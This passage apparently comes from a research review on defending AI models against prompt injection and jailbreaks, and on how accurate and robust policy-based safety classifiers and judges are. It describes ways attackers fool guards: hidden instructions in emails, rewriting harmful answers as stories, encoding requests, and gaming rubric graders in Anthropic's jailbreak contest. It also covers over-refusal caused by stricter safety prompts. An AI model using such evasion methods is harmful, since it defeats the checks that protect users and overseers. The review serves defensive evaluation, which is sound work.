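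An attacker with more time may do better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of nine defence set-ups against an attacking program that kept changing its approach over hundreds of rounds. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held used ordinary software to check replies before the user saw them.

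### Google's experience with Gemini

Google DeepMind found a prompt defence that held up much better. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in which a user asks Gemini to summarise an email or a calendar event, and an attacker uses hidden instructions to try to make it pass on private information, such as the user's passport number. The attacker had to find one text that worked across many conversations it had not seen.

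Shi and colleagues first took attacks designed for an undefended Gemini 2.0 and tried them on eight defences, four of which changed the prompt. Spotlighting and two others helped only a little. The fourth, a warning not to reveal private information, worked much better. The warning came after the untrusted text, while an explanation of prompt injection with examples came before it and had little effect. They think the position mattered a great deal, although the two texts also differed in content.

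They then redesigned the attacks against each defence. In 16 of 24 combinations of attack and defence, the redesigned attack did at least as well as the original. In the other eight it did worse, possibly because the defence gave the search program confusing feedback. A careful evaluation should therefore include both the original and the redesigned attacks.

Google trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks paired with safe replies. A large set of old attacks that had succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 succeeded only 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. But when the researchers designed new attacks against Gemini 2.5, the best one succeeded 94.6% of the time in the calendar test. They acknowledge that they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had tested only the old attacks.

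The training examples included the email tool but not the calendar. In the email test, the same attack method succeeded 53.6% of the time, down from 99.8% on Gemini 2.0. This method was the strongest of the three used, and the protection against it may not have carried over well to an unfamiliar tool.

The researchers also combined the training with the warning. These are the success rates of that method in the calendar test:

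| Model | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 100% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5, trained on attacks | 94.6% | 6.2% |

In this test, the warning protected the assistant far more than the training did. That seems to contradict Nasr and colleagues, but their attackers could tailor an injection to each task, while Google's needed a single text that worked across many conversations. The warning also named the exact harm in the test, unlike the general reminders in Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. Shi and colleagues point out that a warning this specific can block legitimate requests, such as a user asking the assistant to send a passport number to a travel agent.

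### What a safety prompt still achieves

Many people who misuse a homework assistant will ask for an essay, get a refusal and perhaps rephrase the request once or twice. Most will not run a search program or make 200 attempts. A clear instruction to a good model can work well against them. With only a system prompt, Qwen-3 235B refused 99% of plain off-topic questions. McCauley and colleagues tested the stricter wording and found that it eliminated about two-thirds of the failures in direct conflicts. Lei and colleagues improved Llama-3.3's results by 41% by adding text that referred the model back to its system prompt.

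Such additions also had little effect on how well Gemini 2.5 Pro did ordinary tasks in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. It completed 74% of them without a defence, 75% with Spotlighting and 73% with Prompt Sandwiching. Llama-3.3's completion rate, however, fell from 57% to 39% with Spotlighting. The benefit may shrink as models improve. Guo and colleagues found that repeating the higher-ranked instruction made the original GPT-5 Mini more robust, but after retraining, such additions helped little and sometimes did harm.

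A stricter prompt can also make a model refuse more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, sent safe and unsafe requests to 13 models with eight types of system prompt. If *H* is the share of unsafe requests a model refuses and *F* the share of safe requests it refuses, they calculate:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

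*c* = −½ (*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*))

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher *d′* means the model is better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones. A lower *c* means it is more likely to refuse either kind.

The type of prompt affected *c* much more than *d′*. All 13 models refused more readily when the prompt stressed refusing (average *c* of 0.302) than when it stressed answering (0.553). Differences in *d′* were small and inconsistent, and depended mostly on the model. Clearer instructions also made models refuse more without reliably improving their judgement. There is less evidence for the three frontier models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the researchers tested each on only 28 to 30 requests.

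The two values of *c* allow a rough estimate of the stricter prompt's effect. If *d′* stays at 2.4, close to the averages in the study, refusals of unsafe requests rise from about 74% to 82%, and refusals of safe ones from about 4% to 7%. A homework assistant that behaved this way would stop 8 more of every 100 attempts to get an essay and turn away 3 more of every 100 honest questions. If honest questions are much more common, they will account for most of the additional refusals.

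## How robust is a classifier that works from a written policy?

A company can have a prompted classifier, rather than the assistant itself, check each request or reply against a written policy. The classifier's mistakes affect everyone whose messages it checks, so it has to apply the policy accurately, even to text written to mislead it.

### From policy to label

OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard, which it released in October 2025, for this task. The model comes in two sizes, with roughly 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, and anyone can download either one. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains how to use it:

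1. The developer puts the policy in the system message. The guide recommends four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't break the policy, and a few short examples close to the line.
2. Software puts the text to be judged in the user message.
3. The model reasons about how the policy applies. It does this in a channel separate from its answer, and the developer can set the effort to low, medium or high.
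4. The model outputs a label in the format the policy asks for. This can be a bare 0 or 1, the category of the broken rule, or a label with a short explanation.
5. Ordinary software acts on the label.

For the homework assistant, the system message would contain the rubric about continuous prose, and the user message would contain a draft reply. The model might reason that the draft includes a complete introduction that a student could hand in, and then output "not allowed".

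*SingGuard* (2026), a paper on a similar classifier, treats the task as a function of two inputs. If *x* is the content and *P* is a policy made up of rules *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, then:

decision = *f*(*x*, *P*)

Because the classifier's decision depends on *P*, it may label risky content safe if *P* doesn't cover the risk. For example, the homework classifier could apply its rubric correctly and still allow a reply with dangerous medical advice, because the rubric is only about essays.

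Adding rules to cover every risk can also reduce accuracy. OpenAI's early tests suggest that policies of 400–600 tokens, about a page of text, work best, although the model can handle around 10,000. Each additional policy in the prompt causes a small but meaningful loss of accuracy. Real policies are often much longer than a page. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted 3,014 words in the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky and 26,298 in Meta's.

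### How accurate is gpt-oss-safeguard?

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) uses a demanding measure called multi-policy accuracy. The model receives several policies at once and labels each text under all of them:

multi-policy accuracy = (texts with the correct label under every policy) / (all texts)

The table also gives F1 scores on two public datasets, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set and ToxicChat, which contains messages people sent to an open-source chatbot. Safety Reasoner is the version OpenAI uses internally.

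| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | F1, moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

Most of the individual labels could be right even with a score of 46.3%. For example, a model with an independent 86% chance of being right on each of five policies would get all five right about 47% of the time. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so readers can't work out the accuracy on a single one.

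If misses and false alarms were equally common, an F1 score of 82.9% would mean that for every 100 violations, the classifier caught about 83 and wrongly flagged about 17 texts that weren't violations.

The special training clearly helped with multi-policy accuracy, where the safeguard models scored 11–14 points higher than the gpt-oss models they came from. F1 improved by only about 3–4 points. On ToxicChat, the general model gpt-5-thinking did slightly better than both safeguard models.

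OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled samples can still outperform the model. It also says that the model needs too much time and computing power to check everything on a large platform, so OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose what Safety Reasoner should examine. In some cases, OpenAI lets the conversation continue during the check and intervenes afterwards if necessary.

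Independent results fit the first limitation. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 guard models on English and Chinese requests. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 score of 87.0%, while PolyGuard-8B, a trained classifier less than half its size, had 91.2%. The gpt-oss-safeguard model missed harmful content considerably more often than it flagged safe content. However, most of the reference labels came from a majority vote of three other models, so these scores partly measure agreement with those models.

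### Policies with exceptions and conditions

Real policies contain exceptions and rules that apply only in certain circumstances. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models handle them. It paired each of 1,000 conversations with three policies. The first had about 16 independent rules. The second added exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29 rules. The third had about 33 rules of the same kinds but used invented concepts, so that a model couldn't rely on familiar ideas of harm.

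A conversation broke about six rules on average, and the model had to name exactly those rules. The table shows how often it succeeded.

| Model | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | With invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

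Given the whole policy, gpt-oss-safeguard almost never found the exact set of rules when the rules interacted. It did far better when it judged one rule at a time, which suggests that it can apply a rule but struggles to track interactions among many rules. However, the researchers had also gathered the relevant context for each rule in advance, which left the model with less to do. Judging each rule separately also takes more computation, because a policy of 29 rules needs 29 judgements instead of one.

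Exact matching is stricter than many products need, because finding five of the six broken rules is still good reason to block the reply. The test matters more to a company that wants to tell users which rule they broke, or that treats some violations more severely than others.

The models' errors on independent rules often came from reacting to a keyword without checking the context, such as attributing to the chatbot a claim it had only quoted or rejected. Their errors on rules with exceptions often came from matching one phrase to the exception's condition and overlooking evidence that the exception didn't apply. The homework classifier might similarly allow a whole paragraph because the reply mentions grammar and the rubric allows example sentences about grammar.

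### How content can influence its judge

The classifier must read the attacker's text to judge it. A homework assistant could decline to open a suspicious web page, but a classifier that skipped suspicious text would be useless. The policy and the text share one sequence of tokens, so any part of either can affect the label.

The text being classified can influence its label in two ways. It may contain instructions meant for the classifier, which is a form of prompt injection, or its style or format may make harmful content look acceptable. Training a model to prioritize system messages over user messages can help with the first problem, but it is less useful for the second, where there is no instruction to ignore.

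OpenAI ran six tests in which a user's message tried to make the model break a rule in a higher-ranked message, for example by revealing a password. The safeguard models scored lower than the gpt-oss models they came from in 10 of 12 comparisons. In one test, the system message told the model not to say a certain phrase unless a secret condition was met. The smaller safeguard model resisted the user's attempts 51% of the time, compared with 64% for gpt-oss-20b, and OpenAI doesn't know why.

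These tests used gpt-oss-safeguard as a chatbot, which OpenAI advises against, so they don't show how often a message could change the label the model gives it. But they give no reason to think that training a model to apply policies also makes it better at resisting manipulation by the text it classifies.

### Changes of style

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) provide evidence for the influence of style in *Know Thy Judge*. They had a language model rewrite each of 100 chatbot answers, half of them harmful, as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. A person labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels, and the two sets of labels matched at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had hardly changed what was harmful.

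The researchers then gave the answers to four safety judges and measured:

false-negative rate = (harmful answers labelled safe) / (all harmful answers)

| Judge | Original answers | Answers as stories |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| WildGuard | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The often-quoted rise of 0.24 in the share of harmful answers missed is for the HarmBench classifier, which missed 12 more out of 50. This was the largest rise among the 12 combinations of judge and style. When answers were written as stories, Llama Guard missed slightly fewer harmful ones but flagged more harmless ones. All four judges were slightly more accurate when answers were written as bulleted lists.

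Eiras and colleagues also altered the answers to mislead the judges while keeping the harmful content. WildGuard, the most accurate judge on the original answers, missed every harmful answer under two of the three alterations. The HarmBench classifier was the most robust to these alterations, although rewriting answers as stories had affected it most. Neither a judge's accuracy on ordinary text nor its robustness to one kind of change was therefore a good guide to its robustness to other kinds.

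All four judges are 2024 models trained specifically for safety. Newer models that reason about a policy may be less sensitive to style, but the study doesn't test them.

There is some evidence that classifiers that work from a written policy are less sensitive to its wording. Lim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Reliable to Expressive*, gave judges the same 520 exchanges, mostly about financial crime, with three rubrics, one about a specific harmful behaviour, one about breaking a stated policy and one about helping an attacker. The accuracy of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b varied by 2.4 percentage points, from 92.2% to 94.6%, while Llama Guard 3's varied by 24.6 points. The accuracy of the ordinary gpt-oss-20b varied by 1.4 points, so the stability probably comes from the underlying reasoning model and not from the safeguard training.

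### Results under attack in 2026

Current guard models also catch some types of disguised request more reliably than others. *CourtGuard* (2026) reports recall, the share of harmful messages a classifier catches, by type of attack. Recall for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b ranged from 0.79 to 0.98 across eight types. An ordinary gpt-oss-20b judge ranged from 0.36 to 0.88 on the same eight, so the safeguard training made a large difference here. On a ninth type, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and five other set-ups all scored exactly zero, which suggests a problem with the data rather than a perfect attack.

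Wu and colleagues tested ten ways of disguising a request. The most damaging was encoding it to hide its meaning. On replies to encoded requests, the F1 score of YuFeng-XGuard-8B, the best model overall at judging replies, fell from 86.1% to 35.2%, and that of PolyGuard-8B fell from 84.2% to 29.9%.

These are fixed attacks, which nobody tuned to a particular classifier in these tests, so adaptive attacks might do more damage.

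*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) concludes that safety judges are on average only slightly better than chance at assessing the outputs of attacked models. The researchers attacked four open models in five ways and compared the verdicts of four judges, including Llama Guard 3, with human labels for 6,642 outputs.

The task was unusually hard because the sample included only outputs that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out the plain refusals that almost any judge labels correctly. The result shows that judges are unreliable at telling real successes from false alarms among suspicious outputs, but it doesn't mean that they guess at random on ordinary traffic. People judged 5,205 of the 6,642 flagged outputs harmless, so some published attack success rates may be too high. An attack that makes thousands of attempts gives the judge thousands of chances to raise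 a false alarm.

A classifier can also fail because it has too little context. In *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026), a general model checked the proposed actions of AI agents against a short policy that, among other things, prohibited destructive actions without human approval. The model was given the action but not the situation, and it wrongly flagged 25% of acceptable actions. Its trade-off between catching violations and raising false alarms was no better than that of a simple filter for banned commands. This is unsurprising, since the text of an action doesn't show whether a human has approved it. Similarly, a homework classifier given only one reply can't determine whether it completes an essay begun three replies earlier.

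### Can a prompted classifier beat a trained one?

*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) found a case where a prompted classifier worked better than a trained one, so OpenAI's first limitation does not mean that a company with enough labelled examples should always train a classifier. The researchers protected an open model, Qwen3-14B, with one classifier that checked requests and another that checked replies, and compared several models in these roles.

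Gemma 2, prompted with a few labelled examples, did better as a classifier than ShieldGemma, which Google made by training Gemma 2 on safety data. This held across three existing attacks and two collections of harmful requests. On ClearHarm, a collection of unambiguously dangerous requests, the prompted Gemma 2 reduced the attack success rate to 0%.

The researchers set every classifier to refuse 15% of harmless requests, so that none could score better just by refusing more. They call this rate impractically high for most applications, and it favours the defender. When they attacked the whole pipeline with a method designed for it, they succeeded on 71% of the ClearHarm requests.

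Majumdar and colleagues found a similar advantage for general models on social media posts. They collected 4,000 posts from Bluesky, labelled them by hand according to the site's policy, and asked models to do the same. These are the results for 1,000 randomly chosen posts, with each model working from Bluesky's policy:

| Model | Type | Posts flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | General | 6.7% | 0.44 |
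| Llama Guard 4 | Safety model derived from Llama 4 | 7.5% | 0.24 |
| Mistral | General | 9.7% | 0.35 |
| Shieldstral | Safety model derived from Mistral | 34.2% | 0.13 |

Llama Guard learned a fixed list of harms in training, so its difficulty with Bluesky's policy is understandable. Shieldstral's result is more surprising, because its developers trained it to accept any policy, and *Shieldstral* (2026) reports an F1 score of 91.3% on their own test of adapting to detailed policies. People judged only 2.7% of the Bluesky posts harmful. Shieldstral caught 96% of those, but only 7% of the posts it flagged were harmful.

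These findings are compatible with OpenAI's, because OpenAI compares gpt-oss-safeguard with classifiers trained on many good examples of the task they will perform. ShieldGemma and Llama Guard were trained on other examples and other definitions of harm. If the homework company had 20,000 replies labelled by teachers, a classifier trained on them might well beat a prompted one. A ready-made safety classifier probably wouldn't, because it hasn't been trained to recognise what counts as a finished essay.

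### Does the stated reasoning follow the policy?

A classifier's explanation of a label helps a reviewer only if it applies the policy correctly and the label follows from it. OpenAI warns that the reasoning of gpt-oss-safeguard can contain invented content, including language that doesn't match the policy it received. The company avoided training the model to produce reasoning that looks good, because that could hide how the model reaches its decisions.

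In *ConsisGuard*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) describe two ways a classifier's label can contradict its reasoning. In under-enforcement, the reasoning identifies a harm but the label is "safe". In over-enforcement, the reasoning supports allowing the text but the label is "unsafe". A homework classifier would under-enforce if it noted that a reply contained a complete introduction and then allowed the reply.

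The researchers had a language model score each decision on two criteria. Policy grounding, *G*, measures whether the reasoning applies the policy correctly, and decision entailment, *E*, measures whether the label follows from the reasoning. They combined the two:

consistency = *λG* + (1 − *λ*)*E*

The weight *λ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much each criterion counts. Decisions with lower consistency scores tended to have less accurate labels.

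To improve consistency, the researchers had a larger model write explanations for texts whose correct labels were known. They kept the explanations with high consistency scores and trained a smaller model on them. They then adjusted the parts of its network that seemed to link its reasoning to its final decision. Both kinds of contradiction became less common, and accuracy improved. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the average F1 score on five collections of requests rose from 69.9% to 81.6%, only slightly above the 80.8% of GuardReasoner-8B, an earlier classifier that also explains its decisions.

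More consistent reasoning didn't always mean better labels. When the researchers used a standard training method called DPO instead, the consistency score was higher (9.65 compared with 9.36) but the F1 score was about a point lower. A classifier can misread a message, reason sensibly from the misreading and reach the wrong label. The consistency scores come from a language model, and the researchers used the same kind of score to choose the training data, so the scores may overstate the improvement. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that broader human checks would strengthen the evaluation.

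Another way to check an explanation is to see whether it points to the right part of the text. Wu and colleagues measured how many words the explanations shared with the passages their annotators had marked as evidence. The overlap score was between 10% and 13% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, and below 15% for every model. These low scores show that the explanations rarely quote the evidence, which makes them harder to check. They don't measure how often the explanations are wrong, because an explanation in the model's own words may be correct and still share few words with the passage.

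Majumdar and colleagues asked two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, to cite the parts of Bluesky's policy that supported their decisions. Across roughly 1,000 posts, each cited only about half of the 177 rules, though some of the others may not have applied. When the models disagreed about a post, they also tended to cite different rules, so the citations seem to reflect different readings of the policy. These disagreements were hard for people to settle. When two of the researchers judged which model had supported its decision better, their agreement was only 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

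### Why most alarms can be false

Like the extraction detector described earlier, even an accurate classifier can be wrong most of the time when it raises an alarm. Suppose a service receives a million messages, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier detects 95% of the harmful messages and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless ones:

| | Harmful messages | Harmless messages |
|---|---|---|
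| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 |

The classifier flags 10,094 messages and is right about 95 of them, or 0.9%. This share is called precision. If *p* is the share of messages that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

precision = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Precision depends strongly on the base rate, *p*. If half of the messages were harmful, as in many test collections, 99% of the same classifier's alarms would be correct. If a tenth of all requests to the homework assistant were attempts to get an essay, 91% of its alarms would be correct. Rare and serious harms are the difficult case because harmless messages far outnumber harmful ones.

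Majumdar and colleagues measured this effect on Bluesky. Among posts that the site's moderation system had already labelled, 84% were harmful, and the four main models had a precision of 0.87–0.88. Among random posts, their precision was 0.31–0.55. The models also caught 58–67% of the harmful posts in the random sample, compared with at least 96% in the labelled sample. A lower base rate doesn't affect that share, so the harmful posts in the random sample were probably harder to recognise as well as rarer. There were fewer than 30 of them, so the figures for the random sample are rough.

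If a company makes its rubric stricter to catch messages it missed, both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate usually rise. Suppose 100 out of a million messages are harmful, and a stricter rubric raises detection from 95% to 99% and false alarms from 1% to 3%. The classifier then catches 99 harmful messages instead of 95 but flags 29,997 harmless ones instead of 9,999, which is about 5,000 more false alarms for each additional harmful message caught.

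The homework company could tell its classifier to reject any reply with more than one sentence about the essay's topic. That would stop nearly every essay, but also most useful explanations. A more lenient rubric would block fewer useful explanations but miss more essays. Bluesky's own moderation system, for example, produced no false alarms on the random posts but found only 12% of the harmful ones.

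A clearer rubric can work better than a stricter one. When the models received only short definitions of the forbidden categories, they flagged far more posts than people did. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the flags and improved F1 scores by up to 25%, because the details helped the models tell harmful posts from harmless ones. A stricter rule mainly makes a model more likely to flag both. Gupta and Tanwisuth found a similar effect with system prompts that stressed refusing.

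Better wording alone is unlikely to be enough for very rare harms. For half of the alarms in the example to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%, or one false alarm per 10,500 harmless messages.

OpenAI's practice of screening messages with a cheaper classifier also helps, because a larger share of the messages that reach the second classifier are harmful. Suppose the first classifier passes on 98 of the 100 harmful messages and 5% of the harmless ones. About one in 500 of the messages passed on is harmful, instead of one in 10,000. If the second classifier has the original error rates and makes its mistakes independently, it flags 93 harmful messages and about 500 harmless ones. Precision rises from 0.9% to about 16%, but two more harmful messages are missed. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because the second classifier is more likely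 to flag a harmless message if the first one did.

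## What happens when a safety rubric is reused for another job?

A good rubric takes work to write, so developers have reason to reuse it. Suppose the homework company has a rubric for testing its assistant before each release. Someone may suggest using it on live conversations too, or giving it to a cheaper model. The unchanged rubric can fail in its new job because it worked only under certain conditions.

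| Reuse | What the rubric was for | Assumption that may fail |
|---|---|---|
| A grading rubric becomes a live filter | Scoring a fixed set of answers to known requests | Nobody changes an answer because of its score |
| A policy moves to another model | Guiding the model its author tested it on | The new model applies the wording in the same way |
| One rubric trains, tests and guards a system | Any one of these jobs | The test can find the guard's mistakes |
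| An attacker takes up the rubric | Helping people recognise harmful content | Its readers want to prevent the harm |

Few studies test such reuse directly, so much of the evidence comes from experiments with another purpose.

### From grading to filtering

A grading rubric can be very specific because its author knows the request in advance. *Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents DiagSafe, a benchmark with a separate rubric for each of its 3,489 prompts. Each rubric lists the harms a reply to that prompt might cause (4.5 on average), with exemptions for things like refusals and general explanations.

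The researchers had people label 236 replies and compared their labels with the verdicts of three models. Each model judged the replies with a generic safety instruction, with a policy for the whole category of harm, and with the prompt's own rubric. The table shows how often each model agreed with the human labels.

| Judge | Generic instruction | Policy for the category | Rubric for the prompt |
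|---|---|---|---|
| Hy3 | 87.3% | 86.9% | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.5% | 82.6% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85.2% | 84.8% | 90.3% |

Hy3 also wrote the rubrics, which may have given it an advantage, but the other two models improved as well.

A live filter usually has to rely on a policy for a whole category of requests. The homework company can write a policy on essays, but not a rubric for a question that nobody has asked yet. In this test, the category policies did about as well as the generic instruction, so a filter might lose most of DiagSafe's advantage. A model could write a new rubric for each incoming message, but DiagSafe's rubric writer was given each prompt's category of harm, which a live system would have to infer from a message that may be disguised. Li and colleagues did not test their rubrics as filters.

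An evaluator may also be given the attacker's undisguised request. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used Llama Guard to filter a Llama 3.1 model's replies, and then to judge the results. Llama Guard judged 22% of the final replies unsafe on average, and 54% under the most successful attack, even though it had already approved every reply that got through the filter. Most likely, the filter was given the disguised request and the evaluator was given the plain one.

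### Errors that matter more in a filter

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compares how well companies' safeguards resist jailbreaks in areas such as chemical weapons and hacking. The researchers, most of them from the safety organisation FAR.AI, wrote a rubric for each of 360 harmful requests, listing the information they would expect in a harmful answer. They counted an attack as successful only if the reply complied with the request, was relevant and contained at least half of the rubric's harmful elements.

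They checked this automated grading against human labels for 600 attempts and found 89.0% agreement. The grader wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes.

These misses are tolerable for a leaderboard. They make safeguards look somewhat stronger than they are, but the researchers found that error rates were similar enough across models for the comparison to hold. If a company used the same grader as a filter, nearly a quarter of such harmful answers would reach the user. The threshold of half the elements would also be a poor choice for a filter, because an answer with four out of ten dangerous details would pass.

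People can also try again. If the filter's misses were independent, someone who got the model to produce five harmful answers would have a 74% chance of getting at least one past it.

The 2.3% false-alarm rate doesn't show how often the grader would block honest users if it were used as a filter, because it comes from replies to attacks, not ordinary conversations. For example, the homework company's marking scheme might recognise a finished essay on the French Revolution by looking for the royal debt, the price of bread and the meeting of the Estates-General. That may work in a test where every reply is either an essay or a refusal. On live traffic, it would also block a good explanation of the revolution's causes, which the assistant is supposed to provide.

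### Attackers who aim at the grader

In a contest run by Anthropic, people had a financial reason to optimise their answers for a rubric. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would make a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions. They wrote a rubric for each question from the answers of a model without safeguards, and calculated:

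relative score = (points for the participant's answer) / (average points for the unguarded model's answers)

An answer passed if its relative score was at least 0.5. For most of the contest, participants could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

None of the 113 reports passed all ten questions, and nine passed more than six. When the researchers required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed more than five.

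According to the paper, participants "primarily exploited rubric grading rather than circumventing our defenses". The two strategies that stood out among the most successful reports were rewording a question so that it seemed harmless and obtaining very long answers, which earned points through sheer volume.

This conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. The researchers didn't count how many reports depended on a weakness in the grading. A reworded question also had to get past the classifiers, so it at least partly succeeded against the defence. The researchers believe many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores suggested. That is plausible, since a long answer can earn points for scattered facts, but they didn't measure usefulness.

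The contest still shows that people will look for weaknesses in a rubric once they benefit from its verdict. Participants wanted a high score, though, and sometimes got one with a fairly useless answer. Someone trying to get past a filter would want a useful answer with a low score, so the contest doesn't show how the rubric would perform as a filter. None of these studies measured how easily people could find such an answer.

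Anthropic later ran a week-long public demo in which 339 people attacked a guarded model. Four passed all eight questions, and the company judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page about the research, acknowledges that the automated grader gave participants a "tighter feedback loop" than a real attacker. A real attacker would have to follow the model's instructions to find out whether they worked.

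The grader also refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of submissions for one question. Most affected users ran it again. A missing verdict is a harder problem for a live filter, because the software must either show an unchecked reply or withhold one that may be harmless.

Sharma and colleagues made their grading stricter in some respects for later automated tests. A model first translated disguised answers into plain English, and a final check confirmed that each answer addressed the original question. For its own contest with human attackers, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) kept rubric grading and the threshold of half the unguarded model's score.

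### The same policy in another model

A developer who moves a policy to another model usually hopes to get the same decisions. Hazard categories from the industry group MLCommons allow a partial test of this. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) points out that Meta built Llama Guard 3 around them. Other researchers have since given the same categories to general models.

In the *CourtGuard* paper, two general models appear to have used the MLCommons policy to judge replies from nine kinds of attack. Three people had labelled those replies under the same policy.

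| Judge | Harmful replies caught | Harmless replies passed |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b with the MLCommons policy | 89.3% | 90.1% |
| Llama 3 70B with the MLCommons policy | 73.0% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 90.1% | 93.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.4% | 62.6% |

Both general models did better than Llama Guard 3, even though Meta had trained Llama Guard 3 on these categories. With the same policy, Llama 3 missed 27% of the harmful replies and gpt-oss-20b missed 11%, but Llama 3 raised fewer false alarms. A company that tested its policy on gpt-oss-20b and then switched to Llama 3 could more than double its misses without editing the policy. We can't tell from this comparison whether Llama 3 interpreted the policy differently or was worse at recognising disguised harm.

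In CourtGuard, one model argues that a text breaks a policy, another argues that it doesn't, and a third decides. Software supplies them with relevant passages from the policy. To test whether the system could adapt without retraining, the researchers replaced its safety policy with Wikipedia's vandalism rules and gave it 100 edits, half of them vandalism.

CourtGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b each classified 90% of the edits correctly. The ordinary gpt-oss-20b scored 86%, a difference of only four edits. Language models' training data probably includes a great deal about Wikipedia vandalism, so a high score doesn't prove that they relied on the policy they were given.

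The researchers also tested CourtGuard on 33 difficult privacy and copyright cases, using European law as the policy. A legal expert agreed with it in 31 of them (93.9%). But the expert reviewed CourtGuard's verdicts and reasoning instead of deciding the cases independently, which may have raised the agreement.

Training a small model on written policies may not prepare it for other kinds of rules. *UniGuard* (2026) added policies from one benchmark to the training data of a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The model's score on that benchmark rose from 64.78 to 70.26, but its scores on two others barely improved. One of those two was DynaBench, which includes rules such as a ban on emojis, according to Zhang and colleagues' paper on SafePyramid.

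### Following a rule that changes

Lim and colleagues, who ran the test of three rubrics described earlier, also trained a judge to cope with changing rubrics (ICML 2026). They gave GPT-4.1 about 27,000 training examples with the correct labels and had it write a rubric for each one. They discarded any rubric that led a separate judge to the wrong label.

Mixing these rubrics into the training data from the start made the judge less consistent. The gap between its best and worst accuracy on the three test rubrics was 3.60 percentage points, compared with 1.44 for a judge trained only on fixed rubrics. When the researchers started with fixed rubrics and gradually introduced the others, the gap was 0.76 points and accuracy was at least 94.1% with every rubric.

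But the correct labels were the same under all three rubrics. A judge that ignored the rubric and relied on a good general sense of harm would have been equally accurate each time and so looked consistent. The experiment shows that the judge can stay accurate when the rubric is reworded, but it doesn't show whether the judge would apply a new rule. Lim and colleagues suggest that companies could update such a judge by editing its rubric, but they didn't test an edit that changed the right answer.

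The homework company would need that if it decided to allow model essays in language classes. The classifier would then have to accept a French essay it previously had to reject, and a good test would include such cases. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) does this for images, keeping the image the same while changing the policy and, with it, the correct decision.

For text, the low scores on SafePyramid's policies with invented concepts are a reason for caution. But those policies were also long and complicated, so the unfamiliar concepts may not be the only cause of the low scores.

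### One rubric for training, testing and guarding

A company may use one rubric to train its assistant, check live replies and test the finished product. All three then rely on the same definition of harm, so the test cannot find any harm that the definition leaves out.

Suppose the homework rubric prohibits essays but doesn't mention speeches. The classifier lets a finished speech through, as the rubric requires. A tester who applies the same rubric also marks the speech as acceptable. In general:

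true failures = (forbidden replies that got through) + (harmful replies the rubric overlooks)

The test counts only the first group, so it can show no failures while students collect speeches every day, and adding more test questions won't change that. Giving the rubric to a different model for the test may reveal where the first model misapplied a rule, but it won't reveal failures that the rubric has no rule against.

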